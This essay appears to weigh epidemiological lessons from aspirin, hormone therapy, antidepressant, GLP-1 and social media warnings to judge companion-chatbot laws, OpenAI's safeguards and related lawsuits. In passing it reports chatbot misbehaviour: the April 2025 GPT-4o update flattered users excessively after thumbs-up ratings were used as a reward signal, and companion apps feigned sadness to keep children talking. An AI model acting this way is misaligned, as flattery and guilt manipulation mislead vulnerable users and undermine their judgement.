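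In March 1985, Sidney Wolfe of the campaigning group Public Citizen told Congress that more than 610 children had developed Reye's syndrome since the start of 1982 and that 175 of them had died. He called these deaths preventable because almost all the children had taken aspirin. That July, only 9 percent of children's aspirin on the shelves carried a voluntary warning label, and by October 58 percent did, according to HHS's *Aspirin Relabeled* (1985).

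That total is too high as an estimate of what the delay cost. Belay and colleagues report that 84 percent of the patients tested between 1981 and 1986 had aspirin or a related drug in their blood. If the drugs multiplied the risk by 11.3, they accounted for about

175 × 0.84 × (1 − 1 ÷ 11.3) ≈ 134 deaths.

The lower limit of the Ohio estimate, 2.7, gives about 93. Labels would also have reached only some families. If they had halved the aspirin use that continued despite the publicity, they would have prevented roughly 45 to 65 of these deaths.

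Mandatory warning labels on aspirin could not have prevented many more cases of Reye's syndrome, because publicity was already reducing them. Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings*, found that the disease became much rarer just as newspapers and medical journals began covering its link to aspirin in 1982, and that much of the decline came before the labels were required. Labels could still help, since only 53 percent of parents in a 1985 survey knew not to give aspirin for flu or chickenpox. Michaels and Monforton (2005), in *Manufacturing Uncertainty*, credit the labels and the education campaign together with saving hundreds of children, which is more defensible than crediting the labels alone.

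The industry also argued that warning parents would bias the government's new study. Warnings did spoil the study, but only because so few children were still falling ill. Researchers at 70 hospitals had planned for at least 100 suitable cases but found 33 in 17 months. The trade group's president wanted them to continue until they had 200, but the CDC's lead researcher thought even 100 would take at least six years.

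Some people still doubt the link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome. Orlowski, Campbell and Goldstein, in *Reye's syndrome*, examined 49 Australian cases and found that only four of the children had taken aspirin or a related drug. But only three of the 94 children in the comparison group had taken one, so the odds ratio is 2.7, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 13. That range is consistent with both no effect and the Ohio result. Australian parents rarely gave children aspirin, so most cases there must have had another cause. *New epidemiologic evidence confirming that bias does not explain the aspirin/Reye's syndrome* (1989) set out to test five possible biases in the American research and concluded that they did not explain the link.

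According to a Publishers Weekly review of Mark Largent's history *Keep Out of Reach of Children*, Largent finds the causal question murky because Reye's syndrome cases vanished along with aspirin use before anyone could get conclusive proof. The CDC's 1997 commentary on its original report treats the same decline as the most convincing support for the link. The CDC has the better argument, because Hill asked whether changing the exposure would change how often the harm occurred. A bad flu season partly explains the 1980 peak, but flu kept returning after the syndrome had nearly disappeared. Doctors reported no more than two cases a year from 1994 to 1997.

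Nobody has established how aspirin causes Reye's syndrome. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that regulators in many countries acted anyway, and that Britain extended its advice against aspirin to all under-16s after reports of four deaths among 12- to 16-year-olds.

The biggest difference between chatbots and aspirin is what a user can switch to. A feverish child loses nothing by taking paracetamol instead of aspirin, but someone who has confided in the same companion app for a year can't replace it with another product. The Reye's case therefore supports early warnings and cheap design changes much better than it supports closing an app.

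### Hormones and the healthy women who took them

In the 1990s many American doctors prescribed hormones after menopause to protect women's hearts as well as to relieve hot flushes. No large trial had shown that hormones protected the heart. The main evidence came from studies such as the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed more than 120,000 nurses since 1976 and found far less heart disease among those taking hormones. Other studies had similar results, and the effect was plausible because oestrogen improves cholesterol levels.

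The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators stopped this trial in July 2002, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about seven more cases of coronary heart disease, eight more strokes, eight more invasive breast cancers and five fewer hip fractures than among those taking the placebo.

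Miguel Hernán and colleagues, including researchers from the Nurses' Health Study, reanalysed the nurses' data in 2008 as if they came from a trial (target trial emulation). The table compares the results.

| Comparison | Relative risk of coronary heart disease (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| Nurses, current users of any hormones against women who had never used them | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) |
| Women's Health Initiative, whole trial | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |
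| Women's Health Initiative, first year | 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01) |
| Nurses analysed like a trial, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |
| Nurses analysed like a trial, first two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) |

The nurses filled in a questionnaire every two years. If a woman started hormones in March and had a heart attack in June, the usual analysis went by her last questionnaire and counted her as a non-user. It therefore failed to count many heart attacks among users in the first months of hormone use, when the risk in the trial was highest. When Hernán and colleagues compared women who had just started hormones with women who hadn't, and kept each woman in her original group whatever she did later, most of the apparent protection disappeared.

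Age explained more of the gap. The nurses had mostly started hormones near menopause, whereas women in the trial were 63 on average. When the trial's investigators combined their hormone trials in 2007, the relative risk was 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) for women less than ten years past menopause and 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) for those at least twenty years past it. Confounding probably also contributed, because women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier to begin with.

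So doctors acted too early on an apparent benefit, and many then overcorrected. Prescriptions for hormone therapy fell from about 90 million a year to 57 million in 2003. The women in the randomised trial were 63 on average, but people applied its results to younger women too. Some of the women who stopped treatment were in their early fifties, with severe symptoms and little risk of heart disease. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings it had added after the trial.

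Confounding made hormone pills look protective because healthier women chose to take them. With chatbots, it is likely to have the opposite effect, making companion apps look harmful because lonelier people choose them. But a study that leaves out people who quit an app because it upset them could make the app look safer than it is, as the hormone studies did when they missed early heart attacks.

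### The antidepressant warning

The aftermath of the next warning is more troubling because the evidence for it came from randomised trials. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and adolescents. Experts at Columbia University reclassified the reported incidents without knowing which patients had taken a drug. About 4 percent of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide.

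That October the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its strongest kind of drug warning, and in 2007 it extended the warning to people up to age 24. It wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely in the first weeks of treatment, but it did not tell them to stop prescribing.

Many doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people after the FDA warned that the drugs could increase suicidal thinking and behavior. Christine Lu and colleagues measured the change in a 2014 interrupted time series study in the BMJ, using records from 11 American health plans. Two years after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31 percent below its earlier trend among adolescents and 24 percent below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, were 22 percent above trend among adolescents and 34 percent above it among young adults. The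 study found no detectable change in suicide deaths.

Critics accepted the fall in prescribing but not the rise in suicide attempts. Catherine Barber and colleagues replied that poisoning with psychiatric drugs is a poor measure of attempts, because most young people who attempt suicide use something else and because other national data showed no increase. This is a strong objection. The number of poisonings also depends on which drugs people have at home, and those drugs were changing for other reasons.

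In 2020 several of the same researchers went further and estimated that nearly 6,000 more young Americans had died by suicide by 2010 than the earlier trend implied. That estimate depends heavily on the trend. Suppose a suicide rate has been falling by 0.2 per 100,000 a year, and then stays level for six years. Extending the old line gives an excess of

0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 4.2 deaths per 100,000,

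even though no year was worse than the one before. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 was also fairly stable until 2007 and then rose for a decade, while antidepressant prescribing recovered. That doesn't fit a simple story in which lost prescriptions caused the deaths.

Stephen Soumerai, who had led the study of the Reye's publicity, co-wrote both papers. In 2024 he and colleagues reviewed the strongest studies of the antidepressant warnings. They concluded that the warnings had reduced diagnosis and treatment and probably led to more suicidal behaviour, and they called for the boxed warning to be removed. The reduction in diagnosis and treatment is well supported, but the effect on suicide is still uncertain.

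Even if the warning caused no deaths, it could have kept depressed teenagers from treatment that would have helped them. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues pooled 27 antidepressant trials in 2007 and estimated that doctors had to treat ten depressed young people for one more to improve. Across all the conditions in the trials, the drugs produced about seven more cases of suicidal thoughts or attempts per 1,000 patients. As a rough calculation, a warning that kept 310 of 1,000 depressed teenagers off the drugs would prevent about two such cases and forgo about 31 improvements. Later research found weaker benefits for most antidepressants other than fluoxetine (Prozac), so 31 may be too many. But a decision-maker who assumed the warning could do no harm would have counted the prevented cases and missed the larger number of lost improvements.

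This is a reason not to assume that a frightening label on a chatbot does no harm. Someone who uses a chatbot to rehearse telling her doctor about her depression might stop because of the label. But much of the effect on antidepressant use came through doctors who became reluctant to prescribe the drugs. Nobody prescribes a companion app, so the effect of a warning on one depends entirely on the user, and the trial of sycophancy labels suggests that users may read such a warning and carry on much as before.

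### A warning the FDA took back

GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy imitate a gut hormone that curbs appetite. When the FDA approved versions for weight loss, it put a warning about suicidal thoughts on their labels. The warning rested on analogy, since several older weight-loss drugs had caused such problems. One of them, rimonabant, had left the market over depression and suicides. The FDA did not add the warning to the versions for diabetes, although some contained the same drug.

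In July 2023, after reports of suicidal thoughts among patients taking GLP-1 drugs, the FDA began a closer investigation. European regulators opened their own that month, and in April 2024 they concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. The FDA's initial review of the trials also found no link, but each trial had so few cases that a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

The FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in depression, anxiety or psychosis. It also compared 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started another kind of diabetes drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. Because both groups had the same illness and had just begun a new treatment, this comparison avoids much of the indication bias that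 weakens reports of side effects. On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

In a review published in August 2026, *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology*, Schifano, De Luca and colleagues used Hill's viewpoints to assess the same question. They found a weak association, inconsistent results across studies in people, and no clear dose-response pattern. They also found that the reported symptoms were common anyway in people with obesity or diabetes. A few patients had improved after stopping the drug and worsened after restarting it, which the reviewers took as support for a link but not proof. They considered a causal effect biologically plausible, because the drugs act on the brain's reward circuits, but judged the evidence insufficient to establish one for most psychiatric outcomes.

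The reviewers and the FDA had much the same evidence but weighed it differently. Schifano and colleagues want doctors to stay alert with vulnerable patients, and argue that averages across large groups can hide rare reactions. They have a point, because several of the main weight-loss trials excluded people with recent major depression, and the observational comparison covered only people with diabetes, who often take lower doses. But one finding they cite is weak evidence. Among 226 patients in a review of medical records, 9 percent developed a new depressive episode, on average nearly 16 months after starting treatment. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have become depressed anyway.

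The plausibility argument also helps less than it seems to, because both harm and benefit are plausible. Schifano and colleagues observe that the drugs could worsen mood by making food less rewarding, or improve it through weight loss and less inflammation. A chatbot that is available at three in the morning could likewise help or harm its users.

This was a fairly good way to handle a safety signal. The drugs stayed on sale, patients had a warning, and the FDA withdrew the warning when better evidence arrived, about two and a half years after the investigation began. Some people were probably put off a useful treatment, though nobody seems to have counted them.

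The FDA could move at that speed because the data already existed. Drug companies had to run the 91 placebo-controlled trials to get approval, and insurers keep dated records of who starts which drug. Companion apps have no such set of trials to pool, and insurers have no record of when a patient first opened Replika. A regulator who put a provisional warning on a chatbot today would have no comparable way to find out whether to remove it.

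### Phones, feeds and teenagers

Governments are testing restrictions on social media while researchers still disagree about the harm. Teenagers who use it heavily are, on average, more depressed than those who use it lightly, but this may reflect who uses it heavily and why. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a University of Manchester study that surveyed 25,600 pupils once a year from 2021 to 2023. When pupils spent more time on social media than was usual for them, their emotional difficulties did not increase the following year.

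That is decent evidence against a large, lasting effect of total time online. It is much weaker evidence about distress that starts in spring and passes by the autumn survey, or about the effects of what pupils were looking at. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule out shorter-term effects. Two of them still wrote that banning under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Platformer is right that this goes beyond their data, since no pupil in the study had experienced a ban.

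Experiments haven't settled the matter. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* did much to inspire the new laws, and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the analysis mixed very short breaks with longer ones. Someone who gives up Instagram for a day may mostly miss it, as a chatbot user might two weeks after losing an app. They argued that breaks of a week or more tended to improve mood. In the largest such experiment, on Facebook users before the 2020 US election, six weeks away improved emotional well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, but the participants were adults.

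Haidt and Rausch also think that the argument about averages overlooks direct harms such as sexual extortion, bullying and content that promotes self-harm, which teenagers report in large numbers whatever happens to average depression scores. Platformer compares social media to casinos, which exclude 13-year-olds without waiting for longitudinal studies. These are serious reasons for regulation, but they change what a restriction has to achieve. If a law aims to reduce extortion, evaluators should count cases of extortion, and an unchanged average depression score would not show that the law had failed.

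Australia's social media law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts, though children can still watch YouTube without one. The government commissioned an evaluation from Stanford's Social Media Lab, which is following more than 4,000 children aged 10 to 15 and a parent of each. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* describes the first results, which were published in July 2026 and cover the first three months. Account ownership fell clearly, to 42 percent, and platforms removed 4.7 million accounts. But the share of children using social media barely fell, and their offline activities and psychological well-being did not change meaningfully.

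Haidt and two colleagues count the removed accounts as immediate progress and expect account ownership to keep falling as enforcement tightens. Education Next's writers, who want the law to work, reply that they would first like to see less total screen time, and that fewer accounts were never the goal. The evaluation can't yet measure a change in screen time because the researchers did not record hours of use before the law began. They plan to follow up at six months, one year and two years.

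The early result supports criticism of the law so far, but it is not evidence that social media is harmless. If a restriction hardly changes how much children use the platforms, their mental health should stay about the same whether or not the platforms harm them. This was also a simple before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over those months could have hidden a small improvement or decline.

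School phone bans reduce teenagers' screen time for at least part of the day. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) uses an annual US survey that includes about 11,500 teenagers aged 14 to 17. By autumn 2025, 21 states were enforcing a ban. Using a refinement of difference-in-differences, Saffer compared teenagers in those states with teenagers in other states, weighted to match the earlier trends in the states with bans. Teenagers didn't make up for the lost screen time after school, but Saffer found no evidence that their mental health improved. The data end in 2025, only months after many of the bans began, and Saffer calls the results preliminary. Platformer cites several studies in which phone bans raised school performance, particularly among weaker pupils, so a ban could be worth keeping even if it never affects depression.

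A teenager who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay, so an experiment that removes one teenager at a time could make quitting look worse than it would be if everyone left together. This is one of the better arguments for a national age limit on social media. A companion app doesn't depend on a user's friends having it too, so trials that assign chatbots to individuals should come closer to predicting the effects of a general restriction. Regulators therefore have less reason to impose such a restriction on chatbots before these trials exist.

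## What evidence have lawmakers and companies acted on so far?

American states have passed laws on companion chatbots without waiting for long trials. Twelve had done so by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to help.

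### California's first chatbot law

The evidence behind SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, consisted mostly of individual cases, and none of it could show how often chatbots cause harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the bill, describes the suicides of a Florida teenager and a Belgian man, press reports of users whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged, and an experiment in which a chatbot urged a fictional recovering addict to take drugs. It also cites a survey in which people who used ChatGPT as a companion were lonelier than other users, but this could be because lonely people are more likely to use it that way.

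Most of the law's requirements didn't need conclusive evidence of harm, because they burden users very little and a later legislature could easily drop them. Companies must tell users who might think a chatbot is human that it is an AI, keep a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours.

The weak part of California's chatbot law is the information the state will get from it. The July 2025 version of the bill required independent audits and yearly counts of how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. TechNet and other trade groups objected that audits and reports would be expensive and hardly reduce risk. The final law, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires neither the audits nor those counts. From July 2027, companies will instead report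 how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols. The reports may include only this information, so they will leave out the number of users.

Suppose 2,000 users of an app express suicidal thoughts each year. The app's software at first detects half of them and makes 1,000 referrals, then is improved to detect 80 percent and makes 1,600. The published number of referrals rises by 60 percent, although users are no more distressed and the app has become safer. The number would also rise if the app gained users, or if the software started mistakenly flagging song lyrics.

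Lines for Life, an Oregon suicide prevention nonprofit, predicts in its statement *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* that the law will let the state measure the real-world impact of its safeguards. To measure that impact, officials would need to know what happened to people after a referral and how similar people fared without one.

### What "evidence-based" detection requires

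SB 243 also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but does not define them. Connecticut's SB 5 requires evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal users and "clinical best practices and expertise" for responding to them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a first referral, the company must make another referral that follows clinical practice (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

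A sensible reading of SB 243 would have companies evaluate their detection software the way medical tests are evaluated. Clinicians would assess a sample of consenting users without seeing the software's results. The company would then publish the share of at-risk users the software identified and the share of its alerts that were correct, and repeat the evaluation whenever it changed the model or the detector. But the law sets no minimum for either figure, so a company could cite research in support of a method that misses half of the people at risk.

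In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson reports knowing of no suicide detection method that is accurate, validated and usable on a large scale outside clinics. Language models recognise explicit statements of suicidal intent fairly well but are inconsistent with vaguer ones. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

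Better detection of distress would not be enough by itself. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. In an earlier test of 25 chatbots with simulated teenagers in crisis, general assistants gave specific referrals 73.3 percent of the time and companion apps 11.1 percent.

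### Bans on features and on therapy

New York's first companion law, passed in 2025, requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. Its second was signed on 28 October 2026. From 1 January it prohibits a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with under-18s, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

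*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the sponsor's memo, which describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that guilt keeps them talking. This is a plausible account of how a design could exploit a child. The trial of relationship-seeking models supports part of it. Those models made people sadder to part from them, but the participants were adults and the trial detected no harm to their health.

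The ban's drawbacks are moderate. Teenagers lose a chatbot that can draw on what they confided the day before, and Brinsa points out that adults get the child's version until they prove their age. Companies could restore the features quickly if the law changed. But one possible penalty, destroying a company's data, is permanent and could erase the records researchers would need to find out whether anyone was harmed.

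Connecticut uses a stricter test for minors. The provision, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), forbids offering a companion to under-18s if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product "is capable of" any of several behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or putting validation of the user's beliefs above accuracy or safety. This is a hazard standard, like the cancer agency's categories. Even the best model that Huang and colleagues tested sometimes broke their design code, so a strict court might find that almost every chatbot is capable of excessive validation. Connecticut would then have banned companions for minors on evidence that supports a much milder rule.

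Illinois's 2025 law bans chatbots designed to provide therapy and stops companies from marketing chatbots as therapists, according to *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026). Its stated purpose, to ensure that qualified, licensed professionals provide therapy, doesn't depend on any measured rate of harm. But the best trial evidence that chatbots relieve depression comes from programs built for therapy. Residents who can't use one may turn to a general assistant not designed for therapy, and Illinois made no provision for finding out how many do. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends Utah's approach, which restricts access less. Utah requires licensed therapists to help develop and review mental-health chatbots, and requires testing to show that the chatbots pose no greater risk than a human therapist.

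Less has happened outside the states. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that would require companies to assess users' emotional dependence, remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide. Companies would have to assess dependence without a scale that has been validated against clinical assessments. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so regulators can act before anyone is harmed. The act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

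Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House of Representatives had approved the KIDS Act, which would require disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders for minors. Another proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would commission a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health but would stop states from legislating on the same matters. Nine state laws starting in 2027 would let researchers compare states before and after the laws take effect, provided companies don't apply the strictest rules everywhere. Overriding those laws would remove that comparison just as the federal study began.

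### Time limits in Adam's Law

California passed a second law, SB 1119, in 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The evidence was a little better by 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes the experiments on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, and OpenAI's observation that some early testers of GPT-4o spoke as if they had formed a bond with it. The committee acknowledges that the full effects on children are unknown. The sycophancy experiments measured how adults judged their own quarrels, so they support the law's rule against excessive flattery much better than its time limits.

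From July 2027, chatbots will by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, send them no push notifications and, for most purposes, keep no memory of earlier conversations. A parent with a linked account can change each setting. Children whose parents never link an account will keep the defaults, and they may include some of the children with the least support at home. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so the limits will mainly restrict the heaviest users. Nobody has tested a two-hour limit on these users, but companies could do so before July 2027 by introducing the limits first for a randomly chosen half of their teenage users.

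Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets a narrower duty. A company that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a linked parent, unless this would endanger the child, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. OpenAI supported the law.

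Adam's Law provides more ways to gather evidence than SB 243 does. A company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent auditors must describe the company's safeguards and how it tested whether they work. But the first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million, probably including many that make companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The full audit reports are confidential. The April 2026 version would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report, but the final law does neither.

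Companies can also meet the risk assessment requirement without studying children. The law accepts tests of a chatbot's replies to standard prompts if the company explains why it used no other tests, but these tests can't show whether a one-hour limit improves sleep.

### Little causal evidence, and what to do about it

Virginia legislators sent two chatbot bills to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study. The commission's *AI Chatbots* (2026), published in August, found little scientific evidence of causal links between chatbot design and emotional harm that generalise across the population. It still recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harm, companies had not shown enough commitment to safety on their own, and outsiders lacked the data to learn more.

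These two positions are compatible. Weak evidence can justify a measure that imposes little burden, and most of JCOTS's proposals are of this kind, such as crisis protocols, easy exits from conversations and break reminders every two hours. Its most debatable proposal is that the default chatbot for adults should avoid personal pronouns and simulated empathy. Many people like those features, and the evidence against them is mostly correlational. But the burden would be fairly small, because adults could turn them back on by creating an account.

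JCOTS is less convincing when it draws lessons from social media. It is right that companies guarded their data and that voluntary promises often failed, but this is a reason to require disclosure, not evidence about how chatbots affect people. The commission also wants the data that companies report to be reviewed after one year. That would be a useful check on the quality of the reports, but a year of incident reports couldn't show whether a break reminder had prevented any harm.

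Oduro, the policy manager of the research institute Data & Society, thinks laws like SB 243 do too little. Her institute interviewed chatbot users, clinicians and developers, and found that users generally knew they were talking to a machine and took comfort from it anyway. She concludes that disclosures don't address the problem, and wants limits on dependence-forming design for adults as well as children. The interviews are good evidence against relying on disclosures, but they can't show how often dependence harms adults. A legislature would want to know that before restricting a product the users found comforting.

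Ambrose, at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks many of these laws do too much. She favours parental controls, crisis protocols and more research, and opposes time limits, age checks for all users and bans for minors. She warns that acting hastily on insufficient data could deprive people of the benefits of chatbots, especially where therapists are scarce. But she overestimates how much we will learn from existing laws. She describes SB 243's annual reports as covering the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation, which a count of referrals can't establish.

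Oduro and Ambrose agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both doubt that labels and disclosures do much, and both accept individual cases as enough evidence for crisis protocols. They disagree about sycophancy, which Oduro would treat as a safety failure and Ambrose lists among the things policymakers shouldn't scapegoat. Experiments so far support Oduro's view that sycophancy affects people's judgement, but they haven't shown that limiting it would improve anyone's mental health.

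### How OpenAI released and withdrew an update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 took days, and the evidence was much less formal than anything a legislature would collect.

The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful separately. One used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as an extra reward signal, a score that steers a model in training towards some replies and away from others. Thumbs-up ratings tend to favour agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

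Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and tried the update on a small share of users, and the results looked good. That November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that users in the trial preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI said they were worried about its tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the Times reported that staff had found it too sycophantic. None of the tests that decided whether a model could launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

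The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon shared examples of the model's extravagant praise, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI was right to withdraw the update without waiting for proof that it had made any user ill. Users got back a model they had been using the week before, so they lost almost nothing. The company's earlier mistake was to rely on users' approval. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. Because OpenAI restored the old version for everyone, it kept no comparison group that could have shown whether the new one did any harm.

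### What later safeguards have measured

In October 2025 OpenAI published results for a version of GPT-5 that it had revised with help from more than 170 clinicians. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders rated 91 percent of its replies as meeting the company's standards, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians judged 52 percent fewer replies inadequate from the new version than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another about the quality of replies in only 71 to 77 percent of cases.

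This shows real progress in what the chatbot writes but doesn't measure what users do next. OpenAI's figure for break reminders comes closer to measuring that, although it has no comparison group.

Other companies have also added safeguards for minors, according to JCOTS. Google stops its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors, Meta lets parents turn off its AI characters, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. JCOTS reasonably concludes that these efforts show safeguards are technically feasible. But it found little information on how well they work, and some of the people it consulted said that certain features don't work well for parents. Randomised rollouts could show whether the safeguards are effective.

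### Can it cause this, and did it here?

When someone blames an illness on an exposure, courts ask whether the exposure can cause that kind of harm in anyone (general causation) and whether it caused this person's (specific causation). In a lawsuit over a chemical, plaintiffs usually need expert evidence on both.

Epidemiology can bear on the second part as well as the first. If an association is causal and the risk ratio is RR, the share of exposed people's cases that would not have happened without the exposure is

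1 − 1 ÷ RR.

A civil plaintiff has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused her illness. The share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused is estimated as (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, so it passes one half when RR passes 2. Some American courts have therefore treated a doubled risk as an important threshold. The risk ratio of 1.2 in the January 2026 survey of AI use and depression gives a share of about 17 percent, so a depressed daily user who relied on the survey alone would lose. The formula can understate the probability of causation, because an exposure may also hasten or worsen an illness that someone would have had anyway. It also describes an average user, and a plaintiff may have evidence that her case was different.

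In lawsuits, that evidence is often a chat log. Jurors can read the conversation and judge whether the chatbot's messages discouraged a boy from telling his parents how he felt, whereas they can't see how a chemical damages a liver. The plaintiff doesn't need to prove that the chatbot was the only cause of the harm, and in many courts showing that it was a substantial factor is enough.

The rest of such a case is mainly about the company's conduct. In a claim of defective design, the plaintiff typically argues that a safer design was feasible, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. In a claim of failure to warn, she argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't disclose it. Neither claim requires proof of how many other users were harmed, so a plaintiff can win while population studies remain inconclusive. She still has to show that the defect or the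 missing warning caused the injury. This could be hard in a failure-to-warn case, because the defendant could point to the experiment in which warnings about sycophancy barely changed how right people felt they were.

Social media companies have already lost court cases while the research on social media and mental health remained unsettled. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict for New Mexico against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. Such verdicts are findings about a company's conduct or about the people who sued, and they don't show how often the product does harm, because families whose children were unaffected or helped don't sue.

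One of the two best-known chatbot cases ended in a settlement before any court decided whether the chatbot caused a death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defectively designed product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

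Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. OpenAI replied that November that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The first claim is a reverse causation argument about one person. If true, it makes it harder to show that ChatGPT started his distress, but ChatGPT could still have made the danger worse. JCOTS's August 2026 survey of the field reports verdicts against social media companies but none against a chatbot company.

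In a later suit, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence cases against OpenAI on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states sued the company that month, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. States can often win such cases by proving that a company's claims were deceptive, without proving that anyone became ill.

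The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand evidence without suing. In September 2025 it ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots used as companions. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Such demands may reveal what companies knew, but they are less likely to reveal how chatbots affect people if the companies never studied it.

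### Data for the next decision

Five changes would let the next law or product decision rest on better evidence, and most of them cost users little.

One of the two bills that JCOTS studied would have required companies to report, within 15 days, deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies linked to a chatbot. To interpret such reports, officials would also need to know how many users are in each age group and how long they spent on the product. Oduro would add the detection software's false positive and false negative rates and the time it takes to pass a user to human help. With those figures, officials could tell whether a rise in reports came from more danger, more users or better detection.

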